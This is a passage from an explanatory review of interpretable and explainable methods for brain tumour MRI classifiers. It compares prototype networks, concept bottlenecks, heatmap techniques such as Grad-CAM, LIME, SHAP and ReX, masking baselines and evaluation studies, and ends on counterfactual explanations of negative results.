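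Hatherley and colleagues reply that accurate labels do not necessarily lead to better health. A drug acts on the body whether or not the doctor understands it, but a label helps only if the doctor responds to it well. Doctors may avoid a classifier that they don't understand, and patients then don't benefit from its extra accuracy. This argument is plausible, but it does not show that interpretable classifiers lead to better decisions. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* notes that few prospective studies have tested whether explanations improve diagnosis. Patients also may not share doctors' preference for interpretability. In a citizens' jury study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, participants were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

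### The argument from false reassurance

Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods are unsuitable for decisions about individual patients. They accepted that developers could use these methods to look for faults, but wanted hospitals to rely on rigorous validation.

Their central objection is that people fill in what an explanation leaves out. If a heatmap covers a tumour with a bright rim, a radiologist will naturally assume that the network responded to the rim, but the map would look the same if the network had responded to a scanning artefact there. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports a similar warning from Boris Babic and colleagues, who call the result "ersatz understanding".

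*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review written for radiologists, describes the same danger in terms of plausibility and faithfulness. A plausible explanation fits medical expectations, and a faithful one reflects what the network computed. A doctor cannot tell by inspecting a plausible explanation whether it is also faithful. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* gives a practical reason for concern, describing a test of seven heatmap methods on chest X-rays that raised doubts about their readiness for clinical use.

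This is a good reason to test explanations before doctors see them, but it doesn't make validation sufficient. Validation measures how often a classifier is right across many patients, so the radiologist in the invented hospital still would not know which five of the 917 negative results are wrong. Validation can also miss a shortcut that is present at every test hospital. But explanations that look equally convincing for correct and incorrect labels would not help her find the five patients either. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether a particular explanation helps people notice errors, which experiments can test.

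### Grading how much explanation a task needs

Some tasks may need more explanation than others. Mamalakis, de Vareilles and colleagues (2024), in *The Explanation Necessity for Healthcare AI*, propose four categories based mainly on how much human experts disagree. For classification, they measure disagreement as 1 minus kappa, a statistic that equals 1 when observers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

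| Category | Disagreement between equally experienced observers | Disagreement across experience levels | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explainable | 0–0.05 | 0–0.10 | None |
| Semi-explainable | 0.06–0.15 | 0.11–0.20 | Individual predictions |
| Non-explainable | 0.16–0.25 | 0.21–0.30 | Individual predictions and patterns across the dataset |
| New-patterns discovery | 0.26–0.40 | 0.31–0.40 | Both, in more depth |

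If two neuroradiologists label the same scans with a kappa of 0.90, their disagreement is 0.10 and the task is semi-explainable on that measure. Mamalakis and colleagues also consider the complexity of the data. They place structural imaging such as MRI in the two lowest categories and tasks that combine several kinds of data in higher ones. They recommend requiring closer agreement between experts when decisions are critical.

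The proposed framework includes no data, so its thresholds are untested judgements. Expert agreement helps predict whether a radiologist could check a label by looking at the scan, but it is a poor guide to whether the network had a good reason for the label. Experts might agree perfectly about a large tumour while the network relied on marks left by the scanner. The scheme would then require little or no explanation, even though this is the kind of network that most needs explaining.

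### Prototype networks

Grote describes two forms of interpretability by design. The strong form uses a model simple enough to read directly, while the moderate form adds readable components to a deep network. He thinks the strong form may not be feasible in medicine, and it seems unlikely to work on raw brain scans. The moderate form includes prototype networks, which compare parts of a new image with examples learned during training. Rudin describes one that identifies a clay-coloured sparrow by comparing its head, throat and feathers with those of sparrows in the training photographs.

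Wei, Tam and Tang (2023), in *MProtoNet*, adapted the method to three-dimensional brain MRI. Their network distinguishes high-grade from low-grade gliomas, so it assumes that a tumour is present. It makes a prediction in five steps:

1. A CNN converts four MRI sequences into features on a coarse grid of 16 × 16 × 12 positions, each corresponding to a block of tissue 12 mm wide.
2. For each of 30 prototypes, 15 per grade, the network produces an attention map with a value between 0 and 1 at every position. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−10(m − 0.5))) sharpens the map, so that a raw value m of 0.7 becomes 0.88 and 0.3 becomes 0.12.
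3. The network weights the features by the map and averages them, which produces a list of 128 numbers for each prototype.
4. It compares this list with the one stored for the prototype. The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.
5. It multiplies the similarities by learned weights, adds them up for each grade and converts the totals into probabilities.

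Every prototype comes from a patient in the training data, because training periodically replaces each prototype with the closest match in that data. The network can therefore show the new scan beside the earlier patient's scan, with the relevant areas highlighted on both.

Suppose a simplified network has four prototypes, and a scan has similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 to the two high-grade prototypes and 0.3 and 0.2 to the two low-grade ones. The network doubles each similarity and adds it only to the total for that prototype's grade, giving 3.0 for high grade and 1.0 for low grade. The formula from the first section converts the difference of 2.0 into a probability of 88% for high grade. A radiologist can see that the closest prototype contributed 1.8 of the 3.0 points, and can disagree with the comparison.

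Wei and colleagues tested the network on 369 patients, 293 with high-grade and 76 with low-grade tumours. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two grades, because a program that labelled every tumour high-grade would be right for 79% of these patients. They also measured how much of each map fell inside the tumour that experts had outlined. They calculated a deletion score by erasing the areas that the map marked as most important and recording how quickly performance fell. A low score indicates that the map identified what the network depended on.

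| Network | Balanced accuracy | Share of map inside tumour | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN with Grad-CAM | 0.865 | 0.099 | 0.112 |
| ProtoPNet, the original prototype design | 0.868 | 0.007 | 0.609 |
| XProtoNet, a design for chest X-rays | 0.870 | 0.203 | 0.170 |
| MProtoNet | 0.858 | 0.713 | 0.079 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, which supports Rudin's view that an image classifier can be made more interpretable without losing much accuracy. But the test could have missed a smaller loss, because each round included only about 15 low-grade patients. One extra mistake among them would lower balanced accuracy by about three percentage points.

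A network can be interpretable by design in its final steps and still give a misleading picture of which parts of the scan mattered. ProtoPNet bases its prediction on similarities to prototypes, yet less than 1% of its map fell inside the tumour, and its deletion score was much worse than that of the ordinary CNN with a heatmap. Wei and colleagues got much better results with MProtoNet, which adds the sharpening formula and a training objective that encourages the maps to pick out areas useful for predicting the grade. They did not use the experts' outlines in training. *MAProtoNet* (2024) extends the approach with attention at several scales.

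Even MProtoNet's figures do not cover the most important clinical case, the explanation of a wrong prediction. Wei and colleagues measured the maps using the prototypes of the patient's true grade, even when the network predicted the other grade. A radiologist does not know the true grade and would see the explanation for the predicted grade, whether or not it is correct. Rudin criticises heatmap studies for the same practice of showing explanations only for the correct label.

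Similarity can also mislead. The network compares areas as lists of 128 numbers, and noise or image processing that a radiologist would consider irrelevant can make two lists similar. In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues found that image compression hardly visible to people could substantially change the similarities between bird photographs. A display that places two tumours side by side does not show whether the network matched their shape, texture or brightness, so the radiologist has to guess, as with a heatmap.

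### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck network first predicts named findings, then predicts the diagnosis from those findings alone. For a brain scan, the findings might be a mass, swelling around it and a shift of the brain across the midline. Suppose the network scores them at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the final step multiplies these scores by 2, 1 and 1.5, adds the results and subtracts 1.5. The total is 1.25, which the logistic function converts into a tumour score of 0.78. If a radiologist recognises the "mass" as a normal blood vessel and sets its score to zero, the tumour score falls to 0.37 and the label changes to "no tumour".

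This lets the radiologist correct a specific mistake, which no heatmap allows. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 and found that it graded arthritis on knee X-rays about as accurately as an ordinary network. On bird photographs it did slightly worse, naming the wrong species for about 20% of images, compared with about 18% for the ordinary network. Someone must also label the findings in the training scans, which takes much more expert time than marking each scan "tumour" or "no tumour".

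The findings can carry hidden information. The final step receives a number such as 0.80 or 0.83 instead of a yes or no, and during training the network can learn to encode something else, such as the type of scanner, in the small difference. In a 2021 experiment with handwritten digits, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues found that scores for "this is a 4" and "this is a 5" helped to predict whether other digits were odd or even, although the two concepts should reveal nothing about them. A radiologist who read "swelling: 0.83" would not know that the number also contained other information. The developer can prevent most of this by rounding each finding to yes or no, but this may reduce accuracy if the list of findings is incomplete.

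Developers can also test for concepts in an ordinary CNN after training. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes a method called TCAV, which estimates how often a concept such as an irregular margin raises the score for a diagnosis. TCAV requires no change to the network. However, the network does not have to base its diagnosis on the concept, so a radiologist cannot correct a prediction by correcting the concept.

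### Networks that add up local evidence

BagNet, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced in 2019, divides an image into small overlapping patches, scores each patch separately and averages the scores. For example, if 40 of a brain slice's 1,000 patches lie over a lesion and average +30, and the other 960 average −0.2, the overall average is about 1.0, which a sigmoid function converts to a final score of 0.73. Without the 40 patches, the final score would be 0.45. The map of patch scores accounts exactly for the prediction, because nothing else contributes to it.

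Scoring each patch separately makes BagNet less accurate. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, its five best guesses included the correct label for 87.6% of images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, compared with roughly 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. This could matter for brain scans because BagNet cannot compare the left side of the brain with the right, as radiologists do when they look for a shift of the midline. The map also doesn't explain why a patch scored +30. In some scans, the scores of hundreds of weakly positive patches could add up to a "tumour" result without any particular area standing out for a doctor to examine.

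B-cos networks, which Moritz Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2022, can use the whole image. Each filter responds strongly only if the pattern in the image closely matches its weights. As a result, the network's calculation for any one image reduces to one weight per input value, and multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives the exact output. For example, a lesion could contribute +2.0, the skull +0.5 and everything else −1.3, for a total of 1.2, which a sigmoid function converts to a score of 0.77. Böhle and colleagues reported only small losses of accuracy on photographs.

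The network calculates new weights for every image, so removing the skull could also change the contribution of the lesion. A doctor therefore can't conclude from these numbers that the total would fall to 0.7 without the skull. To find out what the network would do, someone has to edit the scan and run the network again.

### Outlining the tumour before classifying it

A developer can also have one program outline suspicious tissue and a second step classify the scan from that outline. If the program marks 4,200 voxels of one cubic millimetre each, the suspected tumour has a volume of 4.2 millilitres. If the second step counts anything above 0.5 millilitres as a tumour, it labels the scan as showing one, and the radiologist can check the outline against the scan.

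DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital used this design for eye scans in 2018, with a second network in place of a simple rule. The system recommended referrals about as accurately as leading specialists. When the researchers tried it on scans from a different type of scanner, its error rate rose to about 47%. After they retrained only the outlining network, the rate fell to about 3%. The fault would have been harder to locate and repair in a single CNN.

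The outline is less useful when the system misses a tumour. The program marks nothing, so the volume is zero and the label is "no tumour". This label follows correctly from the outline but does not explain why the program overlooked the lesion. The outlining program is usually a CNN, so the unexplained step is now outlining the tumour rather than classifying the scan. Training the program also requires experts to outline many tumours by hand, as they did for the low-grade glioma collection.

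### Large pretrained models

Recent brain MRI models learn from far more scans than any tumour dataset contains. In 2025, researchers at the University of Michigan described Prima, a model they trained on more than 200,000 MRI studies from one health system. They reported an average area under the curve of 0.92 across 52 diagnoses. This measure is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it.

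A developer could attach a prototype layer or a concept bottleneck to such a model and train only the new part. This could make interpretable networks more accurate when labelled tumour scans are scarce. However, the similarities or findings would then depend on features that the large model learned from other data, and these features are no easier to read than those of ResNet-50. Shortcuts from the original training could also carry over into the new classifier.

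### Conditions that favour each choice

A developer building a new classifier can train an interpretable network and an ordinary CNN on the same patients and compare them. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The comparison needs a large test set. With only 50 tumour patients, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 86% means two more missed patients, which could easily be due to chance.

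There is a good case for using an interpretable network if it performs as well as a network explained afterwards and its explanations have been tested. The best design depends largely on the available data. Concept bottlenecks suit hospitals whose radiologists record the same findings consistently, and networks that outline the tumour first suit datasets in which experts have already marked the tumours. Prototype networks need only the diagnosis for each training scan, but doctors have to judge whether a scan's resemblance to a prototype is medically relevant.

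Post hoc explanation is more realistic if the interpretable network misses more tumours or if the CNN is already in use. A hospital usually cannot redesign a product it bought, but it may be able to test the product with altered scans. Methods that use the network's internal calculations require the provider's cooperation.

Relying on validation without explanations is easiest to defend when radiologists read every scan and the classifier only determines the order in which they read them. An error may then delay a diagnosis, but a radiologist still has a chance to find the tumour. Relying on validation alone is much harder to defend if the hospital leaves scans unread because the classifier labelled them negative.

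## Showing which parts of a scan led to a "tumour" result

A developer who keeps an ordinary CNN usually starts by identifying which pixels produced a "tumour" label. Grad-CAM does this using values from inside the network. LIME, SHAP and ReX do not need access to those values, because they hide parts of the scan and record how the output changes.

The explanation is usually a heatmap, which shows each region's estimated importance to the prediction. The review *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders* (2025) found that such visual explanations dominate research on neurological imaging, and that researchers paid less attention to whether the explanations were authentic.

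### Grad-CAM

Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced this method in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. For each map, the software calculates how much the tumour score would rise if the values in the map rose slightly, and averages the answer over all positions. This gives the map a weight:

α_k = (1/N) × Σ ∂z/∂A_k(i, j)

Here z is the tumour score before its conversion to a number between 0 and 1, A_k(i, j) is the value of map k at row i and column j, and N is the number of positions. The software then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces negative totals with zero:

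heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σ α_k × A_k(i, j))

Suppose a network has two maps of 2 by 2 positions, with weights of +0.5 and −0.3.

| Position | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 1 | 5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The top right position counted against a tumour, but the heatmap shows it as zero, as if it had no effect. Grad-CAM is designed this way to highlight the regions that support a class. In a network that averages its last feature maps, as ResNet-50 does, the four weighted sums add up to the score z, apart from a constant. Here they total 1.1, which converts to 0.75, whereas the values in the heatmap total 2.7, which would convert to 0.94. A radiologist can't tell from the heatmap whether a case was clear or whether strong evidence for and against a tumour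 nearly cancelled out. The developer can avoid this by displaying the sums before the last step.

Grad-CAM is also coarse. Each position in the 8 by 8 maps of the ResNet-50 described earlier corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. The software smooths this grid as it enlarges it, which makes the heatmap look more precise than it is. Blake and colleagues mention a brain MRI network whose last layer had only 3 by 3 by 3 positions for a scan of 120 by 120 by 120. The value at each position can also depend on pixels far outside its square, because many layers come before the last one.

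### Hiding regions with LIME and SHAP

LIME divides the scan into regions of similar brightness or texture. It creates many copies of the scan with random regions hidden, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple formula that predicts the classifier's score based on which regions are visible. LIME uses each region's weight in this formula as the measure of its importance.

SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. It starts with the whole scan hidden, reveals the regions in different orders, and averages how much each region raises the tumour score when it appears.

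A small example shows how the two methods can differ. Suppose a lesion extends over regions A and B, and the classifier gives these scores:

- 0.1 with both regions hidden;
- 0.8 with only A visible;
- 0.8 with only B visible;
- 0.9 with both visible.

SHAP averages what A adds when it appears first (0.7) and when it appears after B (0.1), which gives A a value of 0.4. B also gets 0.4, so together they account for the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

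If LIME counted all four images equally, it might fit the formula 0.25 + 0.4 for A + 0.4 for B. That formula gives the original scan a score of 1.05, which is impossible. Rudin objects to this sort of mismatch in explanations that are separate models. In practice, LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. If it ignored the copy with both regions hidden, the best formula would be 0.7 + 0.1 for A + 0.1 for B, which fits the other three scores exactly.

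So A's importance is 0.4 or 0.1, depending on the method and its settings. Both values are correct, because revealing A raises the score by 0.4 on average, while hiding A from the complete scan lowers it by 0.1. Anyone reading the heatmap needs to know which effect the colours represent.

This may partly explain why different methods give conflicting results on real scans. Rafferty and colleagues (2022) applied LIME, SHAP and RISE to a breast tumour classifier whose design came from brain tumour research, and found that the explanations consistently disagreed. RISE hides random rectangles of the scan and scores each pixel by the classifier's average output when that pixel is visible.

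Calculating exact Shapley values for 40 regions would also require 2^40 copies of the scan, more than a trillion, so SHAP software uses approximations.

### How ReX searches for a small set of pixels

ReX doesn't give every region a share of the score. It looks for a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the label. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, describe the procedure:

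1. The software splits the image at random into four rectangular blocks.
2. It masks different combinations of blocks and runs the classifier on each result. There are 15 combinations that leave at least one block visible. One of these is the original image, so the classifier has to process 14 new ones.
3. It gives each block a responsibility between 0 and 1, based on the smallest set of blocks that includes it and keeps the label. *You Only Explain Once* (2023) gives the example of a part that is enough by itself, which has a responsibility of 1, and a part that is one of five needed together, which has 1/5. A part with no influence has 0.
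4. It splits the responsible blocks into four again and repeats the test. If the label needs two blocks together, the software leaves one visible while it splits the other. It stops when a block has fewer than 10 pixels or all four parts have the same responsibility.
5. It repeats all this from 20 random starting divisions and ranks the pixels by their average responsibility.
6. It masks the whole image and restores pixels in order of rank until the original label returns. The restored pixels are the explanation.

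Repeating the process with different divisions matters because a single division may not show where the lesion is. For example, if the four blocks meet at a lesion in the middle of the image, all four may have the same responsibility. The last step can also restore a few unnecessary pixels, because finding the smallest possible set would take far too long on a real image.

ReX needs only the label, not the score, which is useful when a commercial product displays only the label. On everyday photographs, ReX took about six seconds per image, while Grad-CAM produced its heatmaps almost instantly. ReX's explanations for a ResNet-50 covered 3–4% of the picture.

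### Sufficient and complete explanations

A sufficient explanation is a set of pixels that keeps the classifier's answer the same when every other pixel is masked, and from which no pixel can be removed without changing that answer. One scan can have several sufficient explanations of different sizes. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) adds a stricter kind, the complete explanation, which keeps the answer when shown alone, changes it when masked, and also contains no unnecessary pixels.

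Suppose that a slice has four blocks, and that A alone or B alone is enough for "tumour".

| Visible blocks | Masked blocks | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | None | Tumour |
| A | B, C, D | Tumour |
| B | A, C, D | Tumour |
| B, C, D | A | Tumour |
| A, B | C, D | Tumour |
| C, D | A, B | No tumour |
| None | A, B, C, D | No tumour |

{A} is a sufficient explanation, and so is {B}. {A} is not complete, because masking A while B stays visible still gives "tumour". {A, B} is complete because showing only these two blocks gives "tumour", masking both gives "no tumour", and neither block alone passes both tests.

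The difference could matter in a clinic. If the software shows a radiologist only {A} and she recognises it as a blood vessel, she may conclude that the label was a mistake. A complete explanation would also have shown her B, which might be a real tumour and would have led the classifier to give the same label without A.

A sufficient explanation only has to keep the label, so the network's confidence can also be much lower than it was for the whole image. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, a network labelled a photograph "wash basin" with a confidence of 0.60, but the sufficient explanation kept that label with a confidence of only 0.04. With two classes, a scan might score 0.98 and its explanation only 0.51. Kelly and Chockler therefore let the user set a minimum share of the original confidence that the explanation must keep. With ReX's ranking of the pixels, matching the original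 confidence exactly took about 53% of the image on average.

Restoring more of the original image can change the result. In another of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a few pixels of a ladybird were enough for the network to label the image "ladybug". When they restored no more than 20 other pixels, the network labelled it a young newt, although it labelled the full photograph correctly. A sufficient explanation therefore holds for one particular way of masking the rest of the image, and a radiologist shouldn't read it as a guarantee that those pixels always produce "tumour".

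A classifier with two labels has to give one of them to a fully masked scan, so a developer should check which one before using the method. Every result with that label has an empty set as its sufficient explanation, because no pixels are needed to produce it. One would hope the label is "no tumour", but "no tumour" results then need a different kind of explanation.

### What to put in place of the hidden pixels

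The network needs a number for every pixel, so any method that hides part of an image must fill that region with a masking value rather than remove it. The choice of value can change the explanation.

ReX normally replaces masked pixels with 0, which usually means black. On a FLAIR image, a black patch inside the grey tissue has sharp borders and looks more like a hole or a pocket of fluid than like healthy brain. In the first section's filter example, masking the darker side of the edge with black raises the filter's response from 150 to 3 × (90 − 0) = 270. Masking a lesion with black therefore removes some evidence for a "tumour" score but may also introduce new evidence for one.

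Suppose a slice with a bright lesion scores 0.90. A developer covers the lesion in three ways and gets these invented scores:

| Replacement for the lesion | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.65 | Tumour |
| The lesion's own average brightness | 0.88 | Tumour |
| Healthy tissue from the same place on the other side | 0.15 | No tumour |

The first two results suggest that the lesion hardly mattered, while the third suggests that the label depended on it. The second replacement is LIME's default, which fills each hidden region with that region's average brightness. This works reasonably well on a varied photograph but changes almost nothing on an evenly bright lesion. Blake and colleagues found that LIME's altered brain scans were too similar to one another.

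A masking value of 0 is ambiguous. Many programs rescale a scan so that its average brightness becomes 0 before the network receives it, and a 0 inserted after that step is grey rather than black. Two developers who both report a masking value of 0 may therefore have given the network different images.

Networks also differ in how well they tolerate masked images, which are unlike anything in their training data. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) notes that the size of ReX's pixel sets seems to reflect this tolerance. One classifier could therefore have smaller explanations than another only because black patches affect its output less.

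The same problem affects Integrated Gradients, a method that gradually changes a baseline image into the real scan and adds up each pixel's effect on the score along the way. It multiplies that effect by the difference between the pixel's values in the scan and the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel gets zero importance even if the network relied on it, so the explanation could leave out the dark, dead core of a tumour.

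*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from recordings of pressure in the gullet, where low values can themselves be the sign of disease. Geiger and colleagues propose that a baseline should show no evidence of the disease to the classifier, look like a plausible medical image, and stay close to the original. Black, blurred and random images each fail at least one of these conditions. The researchers instead generated healthy versions of the images, and they report more faithful explanations on three medical datasets.

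That is probably the right direction for brain scans too, and Blake and colleagues suggest something similar. The drawback is that a second model has to generate the healthy tissue, and its mistakes can affect the explanation of the first model.

### Two comparisons on brain tumour scans

Two studies from 2023, both co-authored by Chockler, compared explanation methods on brain tumour MRI. Legastelois and colleagues reached the negative conclusion mentioned in the first section. Blake and colleagues published figures that allow a closer look.

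The researchers used the ResNet-50 classifier and the glioma collection described in the first section. They kept only the 1,252 tumour slices that the classifier labelled correctly. They ran five methods, mostly on default settings, and allowed up to 2,000 altered images for the methods that use them. LIME and ReX output a set of pixels directly. The other three rank the pixels, so the researchers added pixels from the highest-ranked down until the classifier returned "tumour".

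They then compared each set with the outline that experts had drawn on the scan. Their main measure was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the pixel counts of the two sets. If an explanation has 100 pixels, the outline has 300 and they share 80, the Dice coefficient is 160/400 = 0.40. They also counted the separate areas in each explanation. Finally, they introduced a "penalised" Dice coefficient, which averages the ordinary one with scores for similarity in size and closeness to the tumour's centre.

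| Method | Separate areas | Dice | Penalised Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.1 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| SHAP | 12.0 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 2.4 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| RISE | 2.6 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Grad-CAM often found the tumour but also highlighted small, separate areas along the boundary between brain and skull, possibly because sharp edges are also common in tumours. SHAP highlighted an average of 12 scattered areas, each of which a radiologist would have to check, and for some slices it returned nothing. LIME's regions didn't follow the anatomy, and it could produce different explanations for the same scan even with the same random seed.

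RISE failed because its random rectangles almost never covered the front of the head. Each altered scan had only about a tenth of its area hidden, and 77% of these scans kept the label "tumour". The front of the head was visible in nearly all the scans that kept the label, so RISE marked it as important.

ReX did best, but its explanations sometimes had straight edges that cut through a tumour. It places a square over the most responsible pixels and stops as soon as the square contains enough of the tumour to produce the label. Blake and colleagues also found that ReX and the other methods sometimes marked an eyeball.

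ReX's first place warrants caution, partly because its developers ran the comparison. The penalised Dice coefficient also gives near misses high scores. An explanation that is exactly the tumour's size but misses it completely, with its centre a fifth of the maximum distance away, would score (0.8 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.60, better than ReX's average. The ordinary Dice coefficient does not have this fault, and ReX leads on it too. But the scores vary widely from slice to slice, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 for both ReX and Grad-CAM, so Grad-CAM probably matched the outline better on many slices.

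The classifier may also have trained on most of these brains. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) appears to use the same network and reports that 80% of the patients were in the training set. The explanations could be different for new patients. Every slice had a tumour that the classifier found, so the comparison did not include false alarms, where a radiologist would most need to see what went wrong.

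The later version of the study, *Explainable AI for the Classification of Brain MRIs* (2024), appeared at a workshop in 2025. It adds Integrated Gradients and two further measures of agreement with the outline. Blake, Chockler and colleagues first reported that ReX outperformed Grad-CAM, but they now describe the two methods as comparable, although the Dice figures for both are unchanged. The more modest description seems fairer because they used one dataset and one classifier, and they thought the classifier was probably not a good one.

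### Tests that damaged confidence in heatmaps

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues published an influential test of heatmaps. They replaced a trained image classifier's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. This erases what the network learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change drastically. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, where the networks could only memorise individual examples, and compared the heatmaps with those from normal training.

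Some popular methods failed the test, although plain Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which traces the score back to individual pixels, produced nearly the same pictures after the researchers had randomised the upper layers. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM to get sharper images. The pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any information about classes.

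This is worrying for brain scans, because a method that mostly traces edges would produce a sharp, anatomical-looking picture of any head, including the rim of any tumour. Passing the test shows only that a heatmap depends in some way on the network's weights, and such a heatmap can still mark the wrong region. Any developer with access to the weights can run the test in an afternoon, so there is little excuse for skipping it.

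Adriel Saporta and colleagues tested localisation in 2022, in the seven-method chest X-ray study mentioned in the previous section. They used three CNN designs and ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, on a test set of 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group outlined them again. Comparing the two sets of outlines showed how closely experts agree, which set a realistic standard for the heatmaps.

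Grad-CAM generally located the findings better than the other six methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small findings and those with complicated shapes. Grad-CAM also located findings better when the classifier was more confident. If the same is true of brain scans, heatmaps would be least reliable for small or irregular tumours and when the classifier is unsure, which are the cases where a radiologist would want help. Blake and colleagues did find that all their methods performed poorly on irregular tumours.

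However, a heatmap may locate a finding poorly either because it misrepresents the network or because the network relied on something outside the finding. Neither Saporta and colleagues' comparison nor the Dice figures for brain tumours can show which is the cause. Nishanth Arun and colleagues also compared several heatmap methods on medical images in 2021, and Blake and colleagues report that none located abnormalities as well as a network trained to outline them. A hospital that only wants to know where the tumour is should probably use an outlining program.

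More recent results suggest that a heatmap method's performance on one network is a poor guide to its performance on another. In the final version of their ReX study, published in June 2026, Chockler and colleagues used each method's ranking of pixels to extract enough of them for the network to give the same label. On a standard collection of photographs, Grad-CAM's ranking required 5% of the image for a ResNet-50 but 63% for a vision transformer, a newer design that compares patches of the image with one another. ReX's ranking required 3% and 17%. A developer who replaces the network in a product would therefore need to test the explanations again.

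Chockler and colleagues also question whether a low deletion score, the measure that Wei and colleagues used for prototype networks, indicates a good explanation. In their counterexample, a photograph of a starfish, four separate areas were each enough for the label. Erasing one left three that were still enough, so the score was high even though the map was accurate. A brain slice with two tumours could give the same result, so a developer should look at such slices separately before concluding that the explanation is poor.

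### Why overlap with the tumour is not proof

A heatmap that covers the tumour is not enough reason to trust a classifier. Blake and colleagues assume that an explanation is better when it agrees more closely with a clinician's outline. They also reason that their classifier must have relied on the brighter pixels of the tumour because it saw only single slices. That is plausible, but the overlap between the heatmap and the tumour doesn't establish it.

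To see why, suppose that in the four-block example A contains the lesion, B contains a mark left by a particular scanner, and either is enough for "tumour". ReX might return {A}, which overlaps the lesion perfectly. This would reassure a radiologist, even though the classifier would also label a scan of a healthy brain "tumour" if it had the same mark. The explanation is accurate, since A is sufficient, but it omits that B is also sufficient.

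As Ghassemi and colleagues warned, a heatmap also doesn't show which feature inside the marked area mattered. The network might respond to any bright patch, including harmless swelling. With Grad-CAM, it might also be responding to something outside the tumour, because pixels elsewhere in the scan can determine the value of a coarse square over the tumour.

A developer can test the tumour's role more directly by replacing it with realistic healthy tissue and running the classifier again. If the label stays "tumour", the tumour wasn't necessary for that label, even if the heatmap covered it well. If the label changes, something in the replaced area mattered, and the developer can restore the brightness, the rim or the texture separately to see which of them affected the label.

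## What a counterfactual explanation is and why "no tumour" results need one

A developer can test a "tumour" label well by replacing the tumour with healthy tissue, but a scan labelled "no tumour" has nothing obvious to replace. The radiologist in the invented hospital has the same difficulty with each of her 917 negative results. A counterfactual explanation helps by describing a change to the scan that would have raised the score enough to change the label.

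### Why heatmaps reveal little about a negative result

A developer can use Grad-CAM to compute a heatmap for "no tumour" by highlighting the regions that lower the tumour score instead of those that raise it. In a healthy brain, most of the tissue may lower the score a little, so the colours can spread over the whole head. If the classifier missed a tumour, the map may mark the healthy tissue around it and leave the tumour blank, so a radiologist who followed the colours would look in the wrong place.

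Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, had this problem with ultrasound images of the neck. Their detector first proposes boxes that might contain a nodule and then selects which to keep. LIME, Grad-CAM and five other methods need a box that the detector kept, so they apply only when it has found something. For negative results, the researchers instead mapped where the proposed boxes lay. In their examples, the maps highlighted the border of the image both when the neck was healthy and when the detector had missed a nodule. They concluded that the detector had not focused on anything inside the image. That seems fair, but a doctor could not use such a map to tell a missed nodule from a healthy neck.

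### Defining an explanation of absence

Radiologists do manage to explain absences. If a colleague asks why a scan shows no tumour, a radiologist can point to the most suspicious spots and say why each is harmless. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, argue that an existing definition of explanation, which Halpern developed for causes in general, already covers this practice. They treat the pixels as causes and the label as their effect. A set of pixels, with the values they have in the scan, explains "no tumour" if it meets three conditions:

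- Putting these values into other scans nearly always gives "no tumour". The share of scans for which this works is β.
- In scans that already have these values and the label "no tumour", at least one of the pixels usually belongs to a minimal set whose change would turn the label into "tumour". The share of scans for which this holds is α.
- No smaller part of the set does as well on both counts.

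Because tumours are rare, the definition allows absurd explanations of "no tumour" results. Suppose that 995 of 1,000 scans from the general population are labelled "no tumour". Fixing one grey pixel at the same value in every scan changes almost nothing, so β is about 0.995. Turning that pixel and its neighbours into a bright mass would typically change the label to "tumour", so α is high too. Under the definition, one grey pixel would therefore explain why the patient has no tumour.

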